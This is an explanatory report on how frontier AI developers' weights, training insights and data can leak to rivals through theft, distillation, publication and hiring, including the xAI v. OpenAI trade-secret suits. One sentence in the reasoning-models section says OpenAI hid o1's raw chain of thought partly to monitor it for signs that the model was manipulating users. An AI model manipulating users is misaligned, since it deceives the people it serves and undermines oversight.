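# Secrecy, espionage and copying among frontier AI developers

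## What a rival could take from an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Both competitors and foreign governments want what these companies hold. A rival can get some of it lawfully, by reading published papers, hiring staff away or using the product, but can get the rest only by theft. Information gets out in ways that range from loose talk at a conference to operations by state intelligence services, and the damage depends heavily on what was leaked.

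As of late 2026, the main American competitors are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the five companies in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI. The most notable Chinese competitors are DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba, whose job advertisements Epoch AI has studied. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Yet by July 2026 Moonshot had released a model that rivals OpenAI's and Anthropic's on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

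### From experiment to product

Suppose one of these companies sets out to build a coding assistant that reads a programmer's files, proposes a change, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

Researchers start by training small models to see which designs, data mixtures and training methods help, then repeat the promising experiments at larger scale. Most of the research money goes on these experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. They found a similar pattern in the stock-exchange filings of two much smaller Chinese companies, with final runs taking 22.6%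 of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

Experimental results, including failures, are therefore valuable on their own. A company that already knows which ideas work can skip much of the search and put its money into the final run. If followers do this, final runs should take a larger share of their budgets than of the leader's. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one family of video models. Without them, it falls to about 12%, which Denain and Wu note is a lower bound. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so they cannot settle whether followers spend this way.

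What the team has gained by now is mostly know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, define an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance its efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition takes in both the idea and its working implementation. It leaves out weights (the numbers a model learns in training), raw data and computing power, as well as machine-learning knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built it into an implementation of its own. The report sorts insights by the point at which they apply:

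- before and during the main training, such as a new model design or a better way to filter data
- after it, such as a method for learning from human ratings
- when the finished model runs, such as a trick that makes each answer cheaper

For the coding assistant, an insight might be that the model learns faster when it trains on a project's files in a particular order, which anyone who knew it could pass on in a sentence.

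As such findings accumulated, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months among language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, according to the same report. At that rate, a developer using methods two years out of date needs about eight times the computing for the same result.

Code implements the know-how. A complete training pipeline, which distributes the work over many chips, saves progress and recovers when hardware fails, can reach tens of thousands of lines. A rival who copied it would get many of the team's choices in exact form. The rival may still lack the reasons for those choices and the tacit (unwritten) knowledge of how to tell a healthy training run from one that is failing without obvious signs.

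To assemble training data, the developer collects public code and manuals, removes duplicates and broken files, and pays people to write worked examples. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a competitor may gather much of the same material without stealing anything. The cleaning and selection are harder to duplicate.

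Next, in pre-training, the model learns from this very large body of text and code. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but little ability to apply it usefully. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A rival could want the run's settings, logs and intermediate copies of the weights.

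Post-training then shapes the base model with examples, feedback and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a person or program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The coding assistant, for example, attempts thousands of repairs while a program runs tests on each one. This stage gives the developer new assets, including the collection of tasks, the scoring programs and the ratings from paid programmers. These assets have probably grown in value, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used.

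All this work produces a file of weights. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, has trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. At two bytes for each number, its weights take up 3.2 terabytes, roughly a billion times the size of a typed page describing an insight. RAND treats the weights as the sum of the computing, data and algorithmic improvements that went into them. To use the file, a thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. Many employees know the architecture, which is a small piece of information, and a thief might infer it from the weights themselves. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* is an 80,000 Hours interview with the RAND report's lead author, who estimates that taking the weights avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in costs. Running a large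 language model, by contrast, usually cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

To serve users, the developer copies the model's weights to inference sites, the data centres where the model answers requests. It also builds the model into a product that can open files and run commands. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so their weights are largely on other companies' machines.

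From this point, the company intentionally sends the model's answers to customers, who can save them and train another model on them, a technique known as distillation. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude in this way. If each exchange is a few thousand characters long, together they take up tens of gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of a large weights file. The developer also gains valuable data that only a product with users can generate. Every time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, the developer gets a record of what good help looks like.

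### The assets compared

The table compares these assets. The sizes are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the figure for pre-training data is based on a rumour that RAND repeats about GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

| Asset | Typical size | Where it sits | What its holder can do at once | What else the holder needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic insight | A few sentences, up to a large engineering system | Code, documents, messages, researchers' heads | Choose better what to try next | Computing, data and talent |
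| Code | Tens of thousands of lines for a training pipeline | Repositories, researchers' computers | Read off methods and settings, run small tests | Data, many chips, people who can operate it |
| Data | Over 10 terabytes for pre-training; far less for post-training | Storage at development sites; user records from the product | Study it, or add it to a training set | A training method and computing |
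| A model's answers | Tens of gigabytes for millions of exchanges | With every customer who saves them | Use them as training examples | A model to train, and some computing |
| Weights | Terabytes | Development sites and inference sites | Run the model and adapt it | Chips to run it, and the architecture |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw their main contrast between weights and insights. Someone who takes the coding assistant's weights can use it almost immediately, free of the developer's monitoring, but has only one model, which becomes outdated. Someone who instead learns how the team trained it gets no model to run, but can apply the method to every model they train afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that did much to turn raw language models into usable assistants. A rival that had obtained it before publication would have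 improved each generation of its own models.

An insight is useful only to someone able to act on it. A criminal group could do little with the recipe for the coding assistant except sell it, but it could use the weights directly. Another frontier developer may well find the recipe more useful than the weights, because it already has a competent model and wants the next one to be better. But a smaller developer may not be able to afford to use everything it learns. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million over a more recent twelve months.

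Many techniques for post-training, or for getting better results from a finished model, cost little to apply, so a small team could use them on a model whose weights are already public. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey. Such a link would help defenders, because the most valuable insights would then be harder to leak. Their example is the attention mechanism, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call even though it is part of the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models.

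### Attackers and security levels

Whether a developer can protect any of this depends on who is trying to take it. RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, defined five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It paired each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The 2026 report on insights uses the same scale.

| Attacker's capacity | Resources, up to roughly | Typical operations | Matching security level |
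|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
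| OC4 | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | SL4: likely stops most of these operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

The scale classifies operations, so one government can appear at several points on it. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that matter most to them. The dollar figures count spending on the specific operation and exclude the tools and access that an intelligence service has built up over decades at far greater expense.

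RAND's OC3 category groups insiders with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though some of the measures differ. The grouping is odd, since a senior researcher who decides to copy files needs almost no money. RAND says that SL4 "can likely" thwart its attackers, but at SL5, the top of the scale, it calls this only plausible.

A company can choose different levels for different assets. It might hold its weights at SL4 and its insights at SL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The measures required at a given level also differ between assets. At SL2, the weights must stay on servers and off laptops, which removes a whole class of attacks. No such rule could work for insights, because researchers need to consult and discuss them all day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that the first two levels for insights consist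 largely of ordinary good practice that most frontier developers may already follow. The measures at the fifth level include a ban on remote work with protected insights, on-site living quarters for researchers, and restrictions on their travel.

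## How reasoning models spread from one company to the others

Even housing researchers on site cannot protect an insight that customers notice when they use the product. One example is the reasoning model, a language model trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and at least three competitors had their own within six months. Nobody has shown that any of these competitors stole the method.

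### From o1-preview to R1

The table gives the main dates. The dates for o3, o3-mini, Grok-3 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Epoch AI's model data, which also show that Google and Alibaba had reasoning models by July 2025.

| Date | Event | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek puts R1-Lite-Preview online | 10 |
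| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3, its second generation | 14 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper | about 19 |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini | 20 |
| 19 February 2025 | xAI (now SpaceXAI) announces Grok-3 mini | 23 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 |

OpenAI made the general approach public from the start. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that taught its new model to use its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. The model learned to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck. Two charts show that its accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, rose steadily with the amount of computing used for reinforcement learning and with the amount the model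 used on each question. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems on average, while o1, the fuller version of the new model, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74% with a single attempt at each.

OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the practice problems or the way it scored the model's attempts. It published a few of o1-preview's chains of thought as examples but otherwise showed users only a summary written by the model. It hid the rest partly for safety, because it wanted to be able to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating the user. OpenAI also cited "competitive advantage". Raw chains of thought would have made excellent training examples for a competitor's model.

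OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from customers but charged them for the tokens it used (the small pieces of text that a model processes), as Willison points out in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Anyone with an account could therefore see how much reasoning a problem took and compare that with how often the answer was right.

Ten weeks later, DeepSeek (2024) claimed that its R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems. It published a similar chart showing AIME scores rising as the model reasoned for longer. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, the model solved 52.5% of AIME problems, against 44.6% for o1-preview, and came first on three of six reasoning benchmarks. The model also displayed its reasoning, so the public could now read at length the kind of text that OpenAI was hiding.

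DeepSeek followed with R1 itself in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls it the first really capable open reasoning model. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

In the accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues describe how they trained the company's own base model on maths, coding and other problems whose answers a program could check. One version, R1-Zero, learned from these checks alone, without first studying examples of good reasoning. It solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the team therefore trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. They also reported that scoring each step of the reasoning separately had not worked for them, nor had searching through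 many possible continuations. OpenAI had published nothing this specific, and knowing about the failed approaches could by itself save another team months of experiments.

Whether DeepSeek also trained on OpenAI's answers is disputed. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto czar, claimed "substantial evidence" that it did but gave no details. *Scientific American*'s *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* cites a researcher who could not rule this out but thought, based on other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method, that it was good enough to work without OpenAI's answers.

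### How the idea could have travelled

Publication helped reasoning models spread. OpenAI itself announced the broad method, and everyone in the field could build on years of earlier papers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited DeepSeek's success to new ideas built on other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. DeepSeek's paper then made the method much more widely available, but the paper probably came too late to be decisive for xAI and Anthropic, which presented their models only about five weeks later.

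Competitors could also learn from the product. In OpenAI's tests, people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some natural-language tasks. The gains were largest on tasks where a program can often check the answer, which suggested that the training depended on such checks. But competitors could not tell from the outside how OpenAI had built its collection of problems or which experiments had failed.

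Knowing that the method worked may have been more useful than either. Before September 2024, a company considering a large investment in reinforcement learning had to consider that it might lead nowhere. OpenAI's charts removed much of that doubt. Since most research spending goes on experiments, a credible sign of where to look is valuable even without instructions. A company can hardly sell the product while keeping secret that the method works.

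DeepSeek may also have found much of the method independently. Ten weeks is little time to assemble problems, write scoring software and get a training run working, so the company had probably started before o1-preview came out. In February 2024, its researchers had already published *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm they later used for R1. OpenAI's release may then have encouraged DeepSeek to invest more. The dates fit that account, but they cannot show how much DeepSeek's own work and OpenAI's example each contributed.

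### RAND's six properties of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, who has access to it, the medium in which it exists and how observable it is. Two more, transferability and shelf life, affect its value to a rival. They cite the concept of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI's detailed recipe is harder to notice and reverse-engineer, as the table shows. The entries for the recipe are partly guesswork, because OpenAI has not published it.

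| Property | Question | The concept | OpenAI's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information does it take to convey? | A sentence | Problems, scoring programs and training code |
| Access | Who needs it to do their job? | Anyone who builds or sells the model | The teams that design and run the training |
| Medium | Where does it exist? | The product and its publicity | Code, documents and researchers' heads, with traces in the weights and raw reasoning |
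| Observability | Can outsiders detect or infer it? | Yes, from the day of release | Only in part |
| Transferability | Does it work for other models and tasks? | Yes, for several companies' models, in maths, coding and science | Probably less well, since settings may need adjusting to each model |
| Shelf life | How long does it give its owner an advantage? | Ten weeks at most after release | Unknown |

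The medium was the property OpenAI could control most. It sold the model to customers but hid the raw reasoning, which was part of the recipe's output.

A secret technique's shelf life depends on how long it remains useful and how long others take to discover it. Developers were still building reasoning models in 2026, but OpenAI was the only company to have them for just a short time. The concept also transferred to much smaller models. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, DeepSeek trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on R1's answers, and in DeepSeek's tests this model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on benchmarks including AIME and the science test GPQA Diamond.

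An insight often exists in several forms, and a thief needs only one of them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not match each type of insight to its own security measure.

### How far followers lag

Reasoning models are a single case, but several groups have measured more broadly how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the leading model by an average of four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. For each day up to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, since the open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5% of simulated re-samplings of the benchmark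 data. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

These figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also do not always release their most capable models, and the comparison leaves out any model that outsiders cannot test.

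The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models' offensive cyber skills in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it was comparable only to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. One of these simulations was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

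AISI warns against using these results to judge other capabilities or to predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later tests support that caution. AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

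A lag of a few months limits how long secrecy can have kept followers from a given level of performance, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular secret. Followers can reach the same score with a different technique, more computing or the leader's answers as training data. A stolen technique and an independent discovery could also produce the same lag. And because the lag is measured from the leading model's release, it leaves out any months before then when only its developer had the technique.

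### What company-specific technique is worth

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the value of proprietary technique directly. The three MIT researchers collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each, they estimated training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and recorded the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

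log-odds of the score = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

Log-odds stretch a percentage so that gains near the top count for more. For example, 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. The period effect measures the progress that all developers shared over time at equal compute. The company effect, or "secret sauce", measures how much better one developer's models do than their compute and date would predict. The remainder is whatever is specific to a single model.

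The researchers divided up the differences in performance using a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, company effects 14% and shared progress about 7%, leaving a remainder of 47%.

The equation can also be used to express gains from better techniques as an equivalent increase in compute. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, while moving from the first period (to September 2023) to the last (from July 2024) raises them by 0.69. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. By the same calculation, Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Among models from the same company, efficiency differed 41-fold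 between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Compute mattered more at the frontier. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model in the last. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Technique mattered more for small models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell by a factor of 50, and company technique and shared progress contributed about equally to that drop.

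The company effect is not a reliable measure of the value of secrets. It includes everything that makes a developer consistently efficient, such as good engineering and better data, whether or not rivals know about it. It also misses secrets that did not last. If others copied a technique after four months, most of its benefit would appear as shared progress, and if a company used a technique in only one or two models, the benefit would appear in the remainder.

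The estimates are also weakest for the companies of most interest. OpenAI's company effect corresponds to about a tenfold advantage over small developers, but the statistical uncertainty is so large that the data are consistent with no advantage. The same is true of Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. For many closed models, the compute figures are outside estimates, although the main results hold without them.

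The 5,000-fold growth probably exaggerates the role of compute too. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within the first period. Epoch AI rates it well above Llama 2 70B and estimates that it used about 26 times as much training compute. Starting from GPT-4 instead would cut the growth to roughly 190-fold, which is still far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress.

The study mostly leaves out reasoning models, the subject of this section, because the researchers had no data on how much computing power these models use while they reason. When the researchers added ten of them, including o1, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

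### Do secrets matter?

The argument that secrets matter little is that followers catch up quickly and that compute explains much of who leads. Another developer had a reasoning model less than three months after OpenAI released its first, and open models now trail the best closed ones by well under a year on most measures. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. On this view, a developer worried about its lead should spend any extra money on chips rather than on guarding its methods.

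The opposite argument is that chips are scarce, and a company that cannot buy ten times as many may still be able to learn a method that lets its existing chips do ten times as much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that computing needs halve every eight months. That is about a threefold gain a year, while growth in training compute adds roughly fivefold. By that estimate, algorithms contribute about two-fifths of the combined growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. The same researchers cite DeepSeek's models, which competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the compute, as an example of technique making up for a shortage of hardware.

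Compute also explains less when competitors have similar amounts of it. Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into a larger and a smaller half, which narrowed the differences in compute, and found that company effects explained as much as 34% of the variation in one half. Secrets are therefore likely to matter most between companies with similar resources, and for a capable follower that is short of chips.

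Reasoning models may also make secrets seem harder to keep than they are, because users could see this one at work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights, such as a subtle training trick, are virtually invisible from outside. A company could keep such an insight secret for years, and no study of publicly released models would identify it.

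## Hiring, lawsuits and secrecy between competing companies

A technique that outsiders cannot detect in a product can still reach a competitor when someone who worked on it changes jobs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI have large research teams in or near San Francisco, so a researcher can often join a competitor without moving.

### What a departing researcher may take

California law protects employees who move to a competitor. The state treats most non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving a job, as void. Its courts also reject the theory of inevitable disclosure, under which a company could sue because a former employee's new job is so similar that they are bound to use its secrets. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) traces this rejection to a 2002 case, *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, where the court reasoned that the theory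 would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-compete agreements.

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology cluster around Boston by letting know-how spread faster between firms. Each company loses some know-how when employees leave but gains some from the people it hires.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A researcher who moves to another company may use her general skill at training models, including her sense of when a training run is going wrong, but she may not bring her former employer's code or pass on its unpublished methods, even from memory.

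In practice, it is hard to separate a company's trade secrets from what a researcher knows when she leaves for a competitor. A record of failed experiments can be a trade secret, but she cannot forget which ideas failed, and nobody would notice if she never suggested them at her new job.

Other places give employers more power. British courts can enforce a non-compete clause if its terms are reasonable, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using clauses of up to a year for some of its staff in Britain. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a year is a long time to keep someone from joining a competitor.

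### The hiring drives

Meta ran the best-known hiring drive in the summer of 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence group. Mark Zuckerberg's memo announcing the group, which CNBC published, named 11 other recruits, most of them from OpenAI. They included Trapit Bansal, whom Zuckerberg credited with pioneering work on reinforcement learning for chains of thought, the technique behind OpenAI's reasoning models.

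The pay offers are less certain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who moved to Meta, denied receiving one.

The Scale AI deal also showed that know-how can leak through a supplier. Scale worked for several of Meta's competitors, and a company that prepares a developer's training data can see what the developer is trying to improve. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with it.

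In January 2026, three researchers who had left OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines Lab returned to OpenAI. Two of them were co-founders of Thinking Machines. Caixin Global's *Chinese Engineers Emerge as Prized Assets in Silicon Valley’s AI Race* (2025) describes xAI, Meta and OpenAI competing for top Chinese engineers. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession, and nearly all of them went to OpenAI.

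### What xAI alleged

One of the eight was Xuechen Li, who had joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train its model Grok and had access to components across the company's whole technology stack. The account in xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which the company filed against him on 28 August 2025, runs as follows:

- In June and July, Li sold about $7 million of his xAI shares with the company's help.
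- On 25 July, the day he received the last of the money, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He renamed and compressed the files, and deleted his browser history and system logs.
- On 28 July he resigned, having already accepted a job at OpenAI that was to start on 19 August.
- He later admitted the taking in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present.

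xAI claimed that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work. That is a litigant's estimate, and it is probably too high for OpenAI, which already had a working training pipeline. The files might still have shown OpenAI which choices xAI had settled on.

On 2 September, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued a temporary restraining order barring Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer held its confidential information. OpenAI then withdrew its offer. Li also faced a criminal investigation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), his side raised the concern at the hearing that complying with parts of the order could force him to incriminate himself.

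Later that month xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of luring staff away to get xAI's secrets. The case centred on Li and Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer who allegedly copied material to a personal device before joining OpenAI, including source code and a recording of a meeting at which Elon Musk, xAI's founder, discussed the company's plans. The allegations about the other six were weaker. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026), two had kept work chats on their own devices, and another had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. xAI did not accuse two of the six of taking anything.

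xAI also pointed to OpenAI's recruiter, who had exchanged encrypted messages with Li and Fraiture around the time of the copying. The recruiter had sent Li a link to what xAI believed was a cloud storage location, and a day later he uploaded the source code to a cloud account. In OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), the company replied that the link led to personnel paperwork and that xAI itself described the account as Li's own. It added that Fraiture, by xAI's own account, had deleted the code before he started work.

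### What the courts decided

Judge Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but let xAI file a new version. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the defendant would then have broken the law. Lin found that OpenAI would not have, because xAI had described what its former employees did before they joined OpenAI but almost nothing that OpenAI did. She wrote that "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation."

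The restraining order had also weakened xAI's case, because Li never started at OpenAI and xAI therefore had little basis for claiming that OpenAI used anything he took. Mondaq says other companies should consider this tension before seeking such orders. But xAI could hardly have let an engineer who had admitted taking its files start work at a competitor to find out whether the competitor would use them.

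xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused, saying that it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI's new version relied partly on OpenAI having asked Li about his past work while recruiting him. On 15 June, Lin dismissed the case again, this time without leave to amend. She considered such questions a routine part of hiring and warned that a looser rule could make employers liable whenever they asked candidates about earlier jobs, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. She also found that xAI had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which does not break the federal act, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

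xAI has appealed. In its opening brief, which MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) summarises, it argues that Lin has set "an impossibly high bar" and shown bad actors how to escape liability. OpenAI, meanwhile, wants xAI to pay more than $1 million of its legal costs. xAI opposes this on the ground that it had real evidence of former employees taking its information, according to Clough (2026), in *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid*.

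These rulings concern only what xAI could allege from outside OpenAI, so they do not rule out that some of xAI's know-how reached OpenAI. They also do not clear Li, since Lin wrote in February that xAI may have valid claims against a couple of its former employees.

### Why use inside a model is hard to prove

If the case had gone further, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used something it had taken. In an ordinary dispute, the product may reveal the copying. The law firm Beck Reed Riden gives the example of Autodesk, which sued a competitor whose software had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's. An AI company's customers see the model's answers but not the training code, so they would never see such a bug.

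A competitor's unusually fast progress is another clue. In 2019, the self-driving car company WeRide won an injunction against a start-up founded by its former chief executive. An expert witness testified that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities that the start-up demonstrated ten weeks after another employee left WeRide. The start-up had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the car's roof as WeRide, a position that WeRide's code required.

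This argument is much weaker for language models. DeepSeek put its first reasoning model online ten weeks after OpenAI's, and its own earlier research is a plausible explanation for the short gap. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies widely among a single company's models, so an unusually efficient model is weak evidence that its developer copied someone.

Beck Reed Riden also argues that models are black boxes even to the people who build them, so a plaintiff may be unable to trace a particular capability to a stolen file. Finding the file itself is a different problem, because engineers can read the code that trained a model even if they don't understand what the model has learned. An expert with access to OpenAI's repositories could probably determine whether they contained xAI's files. But a plaintiff gets that access only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which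 each side must hand over evidence, and must make a plausible case before then.

Discovery would help less if a departing employee had simply remembered the secret. An engineer who remembers a good data mixture can write new code for it, and the records would then show only a successful experiment. If she remembers that an approach failed, she can avoid it without leaving any record. Even proof that a technique was used would not establish how much it contributed, since a frontier model combines many techniques.

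Despite these difficulties, companies keep suing. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 and alleged a month later that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its proprietary information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI called the claims speculation and asked the court to dismiss them. In October, OpenAI accused a former employee of giving Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product (Berg 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

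### The turn to secrecy

Since the courts offer limited protection, companies have tried to restrict what their staff and competitors can learn. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Google researchers had published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. A current DeepMind researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine the company publishing such a paper now.

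OpenAI also limited what employees could learn, because publication rules do not stop staff from leaking. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company was using a system it called "tenting", in which only named staff could know about a sensitive project. While OpenAI was developing o1, employees had to check that a colleague was in the project's tent before discussing the model in shared office space. The company also kept some technology on computers with no outside connection and used fingerprint scanners to control entry to certain rooms.

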